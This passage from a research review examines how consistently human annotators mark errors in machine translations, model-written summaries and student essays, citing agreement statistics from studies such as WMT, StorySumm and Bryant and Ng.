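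Their scores for single segments were not stable either. The correlation between an annotator's scores on the two occasions was 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM on Pearson's measure, which compares the scores themselves. On Kendall's tau, which compares their order, it was 0.15 for ESA and 0.21 for MQM. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA did better on every measure, but it did worse on Kendall's tau. With about one error for every two segments, many translations must have seemed nearly perfect, and small changes in score could easily have reordered them.

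Changes to the procedure may help. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested re-annotation, in which an expert revises a finished set of marks. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found higher agreement when annotators marked two translations side by side.

### Longer texts and more languages

In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues published figures for longer segments, many of them several paragraphs long. They compared people with each other and with four language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. They used WMT 2023 data, which has MQM marks in two language pairs, and WMT 2025 data, which has ESA marks in 14. The table gives F1 between people, then the range of F1 between the four models and people.

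| What had to match | 2023, people | 2023, models | 2025, people | 2025, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans that touch | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Marked characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Error-free segments | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.47 | 0.05–0.37 |

Even on the easiest measure, which ignores boundary disagreement, agreement was only about 0.5. Boundary disagreement therefore can't be the main explanation. Annotators must often have marked errors that the other person did not, or marked the same problem in a different place.

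Agreement was lower on minor errors than on major ones in both sets of data. Part of this gap may be disagreement about severity, since a mark counted only if both people gave it the same severity. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors matter more as systems improve, because they may be the only difference between the best ones. In the 2023 data, people agreed fairly well on mistranslations (0.37) and omissions (0.36). They agreed less on grammar (0.18) and awkward style (0.19), which depend more on personal preference.

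In 2023 annotators hardly agreed on which segments were free of errors, with an F1 of 0.10. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that someone will nearly always find a small flaw in a good translation several paragraphs long, and that people will disagree about whether it counts. F1 tends to rise when people leave a larger share of segments unmarked, even if they choose them at random, so the higher F1 of 0.47 in 2025 does not necessarily mean that those annotators were better at recognizing a clean translation.

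Agreement on overall scores didn't reach the usual standard either. Researchers often treat a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement on scores calculated from the 2023 marks fell well short of this, as did agreement on the direct scores for nearly all language pairs and types of text in 2025. The authors acknowledge that this threshold may be unrealistic for translation.

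WMT's report on the 2025 data, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the results vary by language. It uses one annotator's marks as the reference and compares them with the marks of a second annotator and of several automatic error finders. The measure is character F1, with half credit for a match in position but not in severity. The table shows nine of the 14 language pairs that had a second annotator. The first two columns pool the characters from all translations, and the last averages over separate translations.

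| Language pair | Second annotator | Best automatic result | Second annotator, averaged by translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| English–Serbian | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| English–Icelandic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Czech–German | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| English–Russian | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| English–Czech | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
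| English–Chinese | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| English–Japanese | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Agreement was high for Maasai and Arabic because annotators often marked whole segments, and two annotators who both do this agree on every character. They did so because many Maasai translations were very bad and many Arabic ones were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. The high scores therefore don't show that annotators were good at finding particular errors in these languages. Something similar probably happened with Serbian, where some systems used the wrong script, and with Bhojpuri, where some mixed languages and F1 was 0.57. The average for the other ten pairs is only 0.27.

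Lavie and colleagues report that agreement between human annotators averages 0.47 across all the language pairs. This is too high, because the 14 values they list average 0.40. The average reaches 0.47 only if the two language pairs without a second annotator are counted as perfect agreement. Almaghout and colleagues repeat the 0.47 in their summary of earlier work.

The best automatic system on average was GemSpanEval, a version of Google's Gemma 3 model that its developers had trained on earlier MQM marks, which scored 0.13 on the same 14 pairs. The second annotator scored much higher overall, but was barely ahead of the best automatic system for Chinese and Japanese. These systems date from 2025, and none of the models that Almaghout and colleagues tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so neither study shows the limit of what current models can do.

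The values in the last column vary much less, probably because translations that neither annotator marked raise the average. English–Japanese rises from 0.12 to 0.64, the same as Serbian.

The English–Maasai data also show that annotators can agree on where errors are but disagree on quality. Almaghout and colleagues analyzed the scores from the same WMT data and found remarkably low agreement for this pair, although annotators had marked almost the same characters. For Egyptian Arabic, agreement was high on both marks and scores. Annotators were instructed to give a score of zero to any translation in the wrong variety, and alpha for their scores was above 0.90 in every type of text. The instructions seem to have determined both the marks and the scores.

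### Why averages rank systems consistently

Single marks and single scores are unreliable, but averages over many of them can rank translation systems in nearly the same order each time. In the ESA study, Kocmi and colleagues compared 13 sets of translations in pairs. The new ESA scores agreed with WMT's MQM scores on which set was better in 74 of the 78 pairs (94.9%). The new MQM scores agreed with WMT's equally often, although the annotators who produced them had marked less than a sixth as many errors as WMT's group, and their marks had overlapped with their own earlier ones less than a third of the time.

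Agreement on 94.9% of system pairs corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.90 if no systems are tied. For single segments, tau between the same sets of scores was about 0.2.

Averaging helps because many individual differences cancel out. Suppose that the true average penalty for system B is one point higher than for system A, and that annotators mark both systems' translations of the same segments. On any one segment, the difference between the two penalties depends on what the annotator happened to notice and on how difficult that segment was for each system. Call the standard deviation of these differences s. If the segments are independent, the standard error of the average difference over n segments is

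standard error = s / √n

Suppose s, the standard deviation of the score differences between two systems across segments, is 6 points, which is much larger than the real difference between the systems. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the scores on a single segment put the systems in the right order only 57% of the time. The chance rises to 80% with 25 segments, 95% with 100, and 99% with 207, the number Kocmi and colleagues sampled for each system.

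Differences in strictness have little effect on how systems rank if the same people judge every system. An annotator who overlooks half the errors in each system's output halves every penalty and leaves the order unchanged. Roughly this happened in the Croatian study, where one annotator reported 317, 276 and 178 errors for the three systems and the other reported 264, 199 and 132. The first found about 30% more errors in total, but both ranked the neural system first and the basic phrase-based system last.

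The MQM formula doesn't use the position of errors, so disagreement about position alone doesn't affect the scores. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that the error marks are in the right places, or even in consistent ones.

The number of judgments needed to rank translation systems depends on how similar the systems are. Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller studies by resampling their MQM data. To reach an expected tau of 0.9 with the full ranking, they needed 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. They also found that a fixed number of ratings gave more accurate rankings when annotators marked three consecutive sentences in many documents rather than longer stretches of fewer documents.

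Systems with nearly equal scores can be impractical to rank. Two of the English–German systems had average penalties of 2.33 and 2.35. If that difference is real, a study would need about 240,000 segments to have a 95% chance of ordering them correctly, given the spread assumed above. A result like 94.9% is easier to achieve when most of the systems are far apart. The 94.9% also comes from a single language pair, and it changes by 1.3 points for each pair of systems that switches order.

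Averaging can't remove a bias that most annotators share. Freitag and colleagues compared their MQM rankings with WMT's original ones, which came from crowd workers for Chinese–English and from a mixture of researchers and translators for English–German. The correlation was low for English–German and negative for Chinese–English. A human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could came last of ten in WMT's English–German ranking but third under MQM, behind the two other human translations. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert annotators prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. If so, collecting more scores from the same people would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

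### Where overall scores do better and worse

An overall score can reflect a problem that an annotator notices but doesn't mark. To check annotators' attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and showed annotators both versions. ESA annotators marked the random words only 56% of the time, but they gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases. MQM annotators marked the random words 76% of the time, and their calculated scores were worse for the damaged version in 78% of cases.

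ESA's direct scores also contained information that its marks did not. When Kocmi and colleagues used an MQM-style formula to calculate scores from the ESA marks, those scores matched WMT's MQM scores less closely than the annotators' own scores had. Tau fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for the first group, but only from 0.25 to 0.24 for the second. The calculated scores also ranked systems less accurately.

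These results favor scores given after marking errors. They are weaker evidence about scores given without marks. In the same study, WMT's direct scores, which were given without marks, were clearly less accurate than either ESA or the new MQM marks at reproducing WMT's MQM ranking of systems. They placed the human translation in the second-best group, although MQM had put it alone at the top. However, using an MQM ranking as the standard gave the new MQM marks an advantage. For single segments, the direct scores were slightly closer to WMT's MQM scores than the new MQM marks were, with a tau of 0.21 against 0.19.

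Even the worst translations can be hard to identify from a single overall score. Lavie and colleagues tested whether the second annotator's scores could identify the translations that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For Egyptian Arabic, F1 was 0.98. For Russian it was 0.13, no better than that of a program given only the source text. The first annotator's lowest scores may have been rare or mistaken in Russian, but a developer using them to find very bad translations would have had little support from the second annotator.

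Choosing the better of two translations is simpler than giving a score, but experts can still disagree. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed six expert annotators 40 pairs of Chinese–English translations, with one translation in each pair by a professional and the other by GPT-4. On average, two annotators agreed on the better translation 62% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. One pair of annotators agreed on 82.5% of the choices, and two pairs of annotators agreed on exactly half. In many cases the two translations may have been about equally good, leaving no right answer to agree on.

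Yan and colleagues then switched to MQM marks for their main study of 1,600 source sentences. For each task, two annotators practiced on ten groups of translations, discussed feedback and revised the marks they disagreed on before working separately on the rest. Agreement averaged 0.56 for spans and 0.32 for segments, although it is usually higher for segments. Training doesn't fully explain this result, because Yan and colleagues found the same pattern when they recalculated agreement for the English–German marks from WMT 2020, with 0.46 for spans and 0.21 for segments. But they used Krippendorff's alpha for spans and Cohen's kappa for segments, and these measures can give very different values for the same disagreement, so the results don't establish that their annotators found it easier to locate errors than to judge a segment.

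## Finding unsupported statements in summaries

A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it. One unsupported statement therefore makes the whole summary unfaithful, no matter how many others are correct. If each statement scores 1 when the source supports it and 0 when it doesn't, the summary's label is the lowest of the scores:

label = min(statement 1, statement 2, …, statement n)

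A single error makes a summary unfaithful, whereas in MQM each error only adds to a penalty. Annotators therefore can't be sure that a summary is faithful until they have checked all of it.

Annotators check a summary against its source text, even when the source is wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. Calling water odorless in a summary of that passage is unfaithful, even though it is true.

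### From annotations to a single label

Researchers test automatic fact checkers on benchmarks, collections of summaries that people have labeled. Most benchmarks give each summary one label, faithful or unfaithful, but the annotators didn't always judge whole summaries. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) traced the labels in several benchmarks back to the original annotations. The table shows five of the datasets.

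| Dataset | What annotators did | When the text counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Rated the whole summary's consistency from 1 to 5 | Every rating is 5 |
| QAGS | Judged each sentence | Annotators accepted every sentence |
| WiCE | Judged the parts of a claim | The evidence supports every part |
| CLIFF | Marked words and spans | Nobody marked an error |
| FRANK | Recorded types of factual error | Most annotators found none |

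These rules can give the same summary different labels. If three experts rate a summary 5, 5 and 4, SummEval's rule labels it unfaithful, but a majority vote would label it faithful. A rating of 4 also doesn't show which statement the expert doubted. CLIFF's annotators recorded where the errors were, but the benchmark label leaves that out.

### Judging clauses and marking spans

Researchers have mostly had people judge long summaries as a whole. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 included a human evaluation of long summaries, and 37 of those used whole-summary judgments.

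Krishna and colleagues then compared holistic and fixed-unit judgments on the same 120 summaries. Some summarized the plots of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and the rest summarized biomedical articles from PubMed. In the holistic task, three annotators gave each summary a single score, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. In the fixed-unit task, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, usually into clauses. Three annotators decided whether the source supported each unit, and the summary's score was the percentage of units they judged supported.

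Scores varied much less between annotators when they judged clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. For article summaries by programs that the researchers had prevented from copying long phrases, it fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order. Judging a random half of the clauses put individual summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89.

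This is good evidence that fixed units make scores more consistent. It is weaker evidence that annotators agreed on which clauses were wrong, because the standard deviation compares only percentages. Two people who each reject two clauses out of 20 both give a score of 90, even if they reject different clauses. If annotators rejected a random 10% of the clauses in such a summary, the standard deviation of their scores would be

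√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.067

or 6.7 points, about the same as the figure for the stories. The annotators who judged clauses had relevant experience, in fields such as creative writing and education for the stories and in analyzing biomedical articles for PubMed. They almost certainly did better than that, but the spread of their scores can't confirm it. The comparison for the stories also involved different people, since SQuALITY's creators had already collected the holistic scores.

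In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) let annotators choose where each error started and ended. They studied the coherence of computer-written summaries of books and films, meaning whether the story makes sense to someone who reads only the summary. The summaries averaged 35 to 40 sentences. When three crowd workers rated the coherence of 100 whole summaries on a five-point scale, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.19.

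For the main study, Goyal and colleagues showed annotators each summary a few sentences at a time and asked them to mark the span of each error and choose its type. Three of the researchers served as experts and marked 10 summaries, and trained crowd workers marked 150. Alpha for whether a segment of two to four sentences contained any coherence error was 0.90 among the experts and 0.69 among the crowd workers. For single sentences, it was 0.77 among the experts and 0.59 among the crowd workers. For single words, agreement depended heavily on the type of error.

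| Type of error | Experts | Experts, spans merged | Crowd workers | Crowd workers, spans merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New character without introduction | 0.91 | – | 0.69 | – |
| Abrupt change of scene | 0.57 | – | 0.30 | – |
| Missing background on an event or object | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Inconsistency | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Small boundary differences were sharply lowering agreement on the last two types, so Goyal and colleagues recalculated it after extending overlapping marks to cover the same text. If one person had marked two words and another a six-word phrase containing them, both marks now covered all six words. Agreement rose by more than half in each case, and more than doubled for crowd workers on missing background.

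Even so, no agreement figure was above 0.39 after merging. Merging removes the boundary differences between overlapping marks, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from errors that only some people marked. Agreement on changes of scene was also modest, although annotators were told to mark whole sentences, which left little room to disagree about boundaries.

One summary in the study mentions that Gabriel's reputation as a shepherd makes it hard for him to find work, but doesn't explain why. Only one of the three workers marked this as missing background. Goyal and colleagues found that such lone marks were usually real errors, and they kept all three workers' marks instead of requiring a majority.

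The two studies differ in more than whether annotators marked fixed units or free spans, so comparing them can't show how much that choice affects agreement. Krishna and colleagues' annotators checked a list of clauses for support in a source. Goyal and colleagues' annotators had to find problems, set boundaries, choose a category and judge what would confuse a reader, which varies from reader to reader. The studies also measured agreement differently. The fairer comparison is within *SNAC*, where alpha for the same expert marks was 0.90 for segments and 0.77 for sentences, but between 0.18 and 0.91 for words.

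### Spans in summaries by newer models

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reports how well people agree on the location of faithfulness errors in text by language models. Crowd workers, two per text, marked errors in 496 short promotional "highlights" based on hotel descriptions. F1 between two groups of workers was 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the type of error also had to match.

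Only 24% of these workers passed the study's two attention checks, one of which was a highlight describing views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Staff at the travel company trivago reviewed 60 of the marks and found that 32 were not errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked correct statements when they couldn't quickly find the supporting passage. The low F1 therefore reflects the problems of crowdsourcing more than how well careful annotators would agree.

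Bao and colleagues used better-qualified annotators, most of whom were experts in detecting such errors. The annotators marked spans in summaries by 10 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and labeled each span unwanted, benign or questionable. A benign span adds information that the source doesn't support but readers would find acceptable. The researchers chose summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed.

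The agreement figures for these spans compare whole summaries. Bao and colleagues took the most serious label each annotator had used in a summary and compared those labels. Alpha was 0.68 when annotators only had to separate unwanted errors from everything acceptable, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option. If one annotator marked the first sentence as unwanted and another marked the last, they would count as agreeing perfectly. The annotators had also discussed their differences before these figures were calculated, and alpha was as low as 0 in some cases before that discussion.

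*LongNovel* (2026) avoids the problem of deciding where an error begins and ends by having annotators name the sentence that contains it in a summary of a novel. The annotators also explain what is wrong. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types. Smaller spans are hard to standardize because, as *Enoki* (2026) points out, annotators often mark a whole phrase that contains the unsupported content.

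*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sentence description of each error instead of a marked span. In one example, a summary mentions "a record number of sales" when the source gives a sales figure but doesn't call it a record. An annotator could reasonably mark "record number of sales", "record number" or just "record". With descriptions, two people can report the same error without marking the same words, although someone has to decide which descriptions match.

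### Errors that agreeing annotators missed

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested whether high agreement means that annotators have found the errors. They collected 32 amateur short stories from Reddit and had language models write three summaries of each. Three freelancers judged every sentence in the 96 summaries, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.85. This is surprisingly high given that all three rejected the same sentence in only 14 of the 35 summaries counted as unfaithful.

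The researchers then checked the same summaries in two other ways. In the first, three of the researchers acted as experts, judging each summary as a whole and discussing it until they agreed. Before the discussion, all three had given the same label to only 46% of the summaries. In the second, a hybrid method, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three new freelancers considered each suggestion before judging the summary. The researchers reviewed the errors from the hybrid method, removed the false ones, and combined the results of all three methods. The combined set contained 60 unfaithful summaries.

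| Method | Summaries called unfaithful | Kept in the merged set | Found by no other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Experts, after discussion | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 6 |

The freelancers with a kappa of 0.85 missed 25 of the 60 summaries with errors. Subbiah and colleagues write that this method found two thirds of the errors, but by their own counts it found 58% of the summaries. The merged set is probably incomplete too, since each method found summaries that the other two missed.

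Many of the missed errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one story, a goddess approaches a man who turns her down, and his husband calls her a Karen. In the summary, the man himself calls her that. If all three annotators remember the insult but not who spoke it, they will accept the sentence and agree perfectly while missing the error.

The choice of annotators made an even larger difference. In an early trial, Subbiah and colleagues asked for one label per summary. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for freelancers on Upwork and 45% for the researchers. Annotators who call nearly every summary faithful will agree with each other nearly all the time, so raw agreement would have made the least careful group look reliable.

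The errors may also be getting harder to agree on. The freelancers were unanimous about 9 of the 15 unfaithful summaries they found from older models, such as Claude 2, but only 5 of the 20 they found from newer models, such as GPT-4. These numbers are small, but in the Croatian translation study agreement also fell as systems improved.

Summaries of whole books are harder to check because it is expensive to pay annotators to read a book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read a recent book for pleasure. GPT-4 divided summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims, and the readers labeled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify.

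For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second reader. The two readers gave the same label to 91.3% of 115 claims, and kappa was 0.62. Most claims were faithful, so the readers would have agreed on about 77% of them by chance.

Readers were also consistent with themselves. Each judged five summaries of the same book. Kim and colleagues checked five of the books and found 46 claims from the first summary that reappeared in different words in the last, and the readers had given every one the same label both times. When MQM annotators repeated their work after two months, less than a third of their marks overlapped, but they had to find the errors again rather than judge claims they were given.

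Readers found only 4 of the 130 summaries completely faithful. Two people applying the strict rule to these summaries would almost always agree that a summary was unfaithful, even if they objected to different claims in it.

### The averaging-bias test

Zhang and colleagues propose another reason people accept faulty summaries. Checking every statement is tiring, so annotators may rely on an overall impression and accept a summary when most of it is right. Their labels should then match the average sentence score better than the lowest one. For a summary with two good sentences, each scored 1, and one bad sentence, scored 0, the average is 0.67 and the lowest score is 0.

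To test this, Zhang and colleagues needed a score for every sentence, which their four benchmarks didn't provide, so they had five fairly small language models judge each sentence against the source: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and three sizes of Qwen3. For each model, they calculated the minimum and mean of each summary's sentence scores and measured how well each correlated with the human labels.

If the sentence scores were perfect and annotators applied the strict rule, the minimum would equal the human label, for a correlation of 1. The mean would do worse. Suppose a summary has M sentences and each is faithful with probability p, independently of the others. The correlation r between the mean and the label is then given by

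r² = M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

With three sentences and p = 0.8, r is 0.89. If the mean matches real labels better than the minimum, annotators probably weren't applying the strict rule.

Model errors complicate this because they distort the minimum more than the mean. One false alarm in a faithful ten-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but the mean only to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model could misjudge sentences before the mean would work better than the minimum, even if annotators were strict. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for the AggreFact-CNN benchmark and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, the mean would not work better at any error rate below 50%. The researchers labeled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand, and every model's estimated error rate was below the limit.

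Finally, they looked for summaries labeled faithful in which all five models had rejected a sentence. They reviewed the rejected sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark. The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the models.

| Benchmark | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | Models for which the mean did better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
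|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The confirmed errors are the most convincing part of the study. One news summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article had said their manager was six games from the title. The figures of 50% to 89% apply only to sentences that all five models rejected, not to all sentences labelled faithful. The researchers did the reviewing themselves, and because they had to label only the flagged sentences, they could tell which ones the models had rejected.

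The correlations are less convincing. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the minimum did better for two of the five models. Zhang and colleagues respond with a simulation in which the gap on AggreFact-CNN is only 0.03 when 60% of the labels come from averaging. A small gap is thus consistent with a large bias, but it isn't evidence of one. They also write that the confidence intervals for the models' error rates lie entirely below the limits, but in their table the intervals for AggreFact-CNN reach 22% to 26%, above the limit of 17.5%.

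The two benchmarks with consistent results also have problems. In AggreFact-Other, which consists largely of answers to questions, 54% of the sentences the researchers checked by hand were fragments or too unclear to label. For two of the models, the highest sentence score matched the human labels better than the mean did. Annotators would match the highest score if they accepted a text when even one sentence was right, but it is hard to believe that they did that. Something other than averaging probably affected these correlations.

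HaluEval's creators took summaries that a news site had published with its articles and assumed they were faithful, without having annotators check them. Some of the confirmed errors are leftover web text, which Zhang and colleagues found especially often in HaluEval. These errors are faults in the benchmark, but they can't show how annotators combine their judgments.

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that annotators average, because neither the correlations nor the manual review can show whether an annotator forgave an error or missed it. Suppose an annotator applies the strict rule but overlooks each bad sentence half the time. That annotator will accept a summary with one bad sentence 50% of the time and a summary with three only 12.5% of the time. The labels will then follow the proportion of good sentences, as they would if the annotator had knowingly forgiven small errors.

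Shorter units don't completely solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on TofuEval and MSumBench, two datasets in which people had judged single sentences. They divided each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the mean claim score outperformed the minimum for every model on both datasets. They then checked ten flagged sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. One sentence that people had accepted cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386.

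If human labels behave like averages, automatic checkers that also average will score better against them. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) presents a checker that scores each sentence and takes the mean. It did best in the paper's tests on AggreFact and DiverSumm. Some of that success could come from matching the annotators' leniency, although the checker may also be better at judging sentences.

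### Unanimous labels that were wrong

Researchers who rechecked other datasets found errors in many summaries that people had accepted. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest further errors in DeFacto, a dataset with human labels and explanations of errors, and reviewed the suggestions by hand. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries labeled faithful. The number of known errors in the whole set rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Two reviewers who checked the same 150 examples reached a kappa of 0.73, so they mostly agreed on which suggestions were real errors.

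*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu et al., 2026) compared labels from SummEval and QAGS with the judgments of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 disagreements in QAGS and 100 of the 242 in SummEval. In 34 of the SummEval cases, both models had found an unsupported statement in a summary that the benchmark labeled faithful. The reviewers agreed with the models in all 34, and in QAGS they did so in 9 cases out of 10.

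A "faithful" label in SummEval means that all three experts gave the summary the highest consistency score. If the reviewers were right, all three experts agreed on the wrong answer 34 times. The experts may have noticed some of the errors and thought them too small to matter, but the StorySumm results suggest that people overlook many errors.

The figure of 34 out of 34 may be too high, because the reviewers saw the models' marked spans and explanations, and a plausible explanation can evidently persuade people that a correct statement is wrong. In the StorySumm study, 15 of the 65 summaries that freelancers rejected after reading GPT-4's suggestions were faithful.

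Atasoy and colleagues also found faithful summaries that had been labelled unfaithful. Both models accepted 29 of the SummEval summaries with an unfaithful label, and the reviewers agreed with the models on 21 of them. SummEval's rule makes such mistakes likely, since one expert's score of 4 is enough for a summary to be labelled unfaithful.

Majority voting prevents one overly strict annotator from deciding the label, but it also discards errors that only one person notices. Suppose three annotators each have a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, independently of one another. At least one of them will notice it 66% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 22% of the time. All three will miss it 34% of the time and accept the summary, and an agreement score will treat this the same as correctly accepting a faithful summary.

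## Grammar marks and overall grades in essays

Teachers often mark the mistakes in an essay and give it an overall grade at the same time. Researchers have mostly studied marks and grades separately, so the evidence on each usually comes from different essays.

### How well raters agree on grades

Raters usually choose a holistic grade using a rubric, which describes a typical essay at each level. On a six-point scale, a 4 might go to an essay with a clear argument and occasional lapses in organization and language. Testing organizations train new raters on sample essays that senior raters have already graded, and let them start work once their grades match the senior raters' closely enough. Two raters grade each essay independently, and a third may decide if the two grades differ by more than a point.

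Raters who work this way agree fairly well. ASAP is a public set of about 13,000 essays by American school students, released by the Hewlett Foundation for a 2012 competition. Quadratic weighted kappa between its two raters ranges from roughly 0.6 to 0.85 across eight essay questions. On the first question, graded from 1 to 6, the raters chose the same grade a little under two thirds of the time and were almost never more than one point apart.

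Reports on essay scoring often count grades one point apart as agreement, which produces much higher percentages. Suppose two raters ignore the essays and assign grades at random, giving a 2 to 10% of them, a 3 to 40%, a 4 to 40% and a 5 to 10%. They will give the same grade 34% of the time and be within one point 82% of the time.

Narrow scales have a similar effect. If the six grades become three bands (1–2, 3–4 and 5–6), the same random raters will agree on the band for 66% of the essays. Quadratic weighted kappa would be 0 on either scale, because it corrects for chance.

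Training raises agreement in a less artificial way. Raters all learn the same standards from the rubric and sample essays, such as how much bad spelling should count against a good argument, though those standards may not be the best ones.

People who mark grammar sometimes get much less guidance than trained essay raters. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) collected corrections of the same 50 essays from ten native speakers of British English. Seven of the ten were freelancers, who received detailed feedback on two practice essays. They were told what to mark only if they had missed something obvious, because Bryant and Ng wanted to preserve the differences between annotators. These annotators therefore differ from trained essay raters in how much training they received, as well as in their task.

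Other projects train annotators toward a single standard. *Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations* (2023) describes EXPECT, a set of corrected sentences in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each correction. The annotators practiced until their F1 scores were comparable to the main author's. An inspector then rechecked 10% of each batch, and the whole batch went to another annotator if F1 was below 0.90.

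### One clumsy phrase, several corrections

Annotators who mark errors in a learner's writing usually correct them too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Grammar Error Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the most common format, in which annotators record where each error starts and ends, its type and the correction. As in translation, annotators with different corrections in mind may mark different words.

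Bryant and Ng's study included the sentence "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today". One annotator removed "vital", which meant also changing "a" to "an", and wrote "an important role". Another removed "important" and wrote "a vital role". Both corrections are good English, and both annotators were reacting to the same awkward pair of adjectives, but they put the error at different words.

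Other annotators changed "vital" to "vitally", or kept both adjectives and put "and" or a comma between them. One left the whole sentence unchanged. All ten annotators produced different versions of another sentence, which contained the phrases "in the nutshell" and "genetic testing result".

Some projects don't ask annotators to mark errors, so the recorded location of an error can depend partly on software. Palma Gomez and Rozovskaya (2024), in *Multi-Reference Benchmarks for Russian Grammatical Error Correction*, had annotators rewrite whole sentences, then used a program called ERRANT to locate the changes by comparing the two versions. When they also ran ERRANT on sentences in which people had marked the errors by hand, its spans differed from the hand-marked ones in about 5% of sentences. In one case, an annotator had marked three separate changes and the program merged two of them.

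### Ten annotators on the same essays

Bryant and Ng's 50 essays came from 25 students at the National University of Singapore and averaged about 600 words. The annotators highlighted the smallest stretch of text that contained each error, corrected the error and assigned it to one of 28 categories. They spent about 45 minutes on each essay.

One annotator made 2,391 corrections and another made 5,560, so F1 between these two could have been at most 0.60.

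Bryant and Ng scored the annotators against each other with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Researchers prefer this measure for grammar checkers because they care more about the corrections being right than about the checker finding every error. When Bryant and Ng scored one annotator against several others, they compared each sentence with whichever of the others' versions gave the best score.

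| Annotators in the reference | Average F0.5 for a human annotator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.73 |

The score of 0.46 is lower than it would be for location alone, because annotators who mark the same words but correct them differently are counted as disagreeing. Bryant and Ng don't report a separate score for location, so their result can't be compared directly with the F1 scores for translation marks, which are calculated without regard to corrections.

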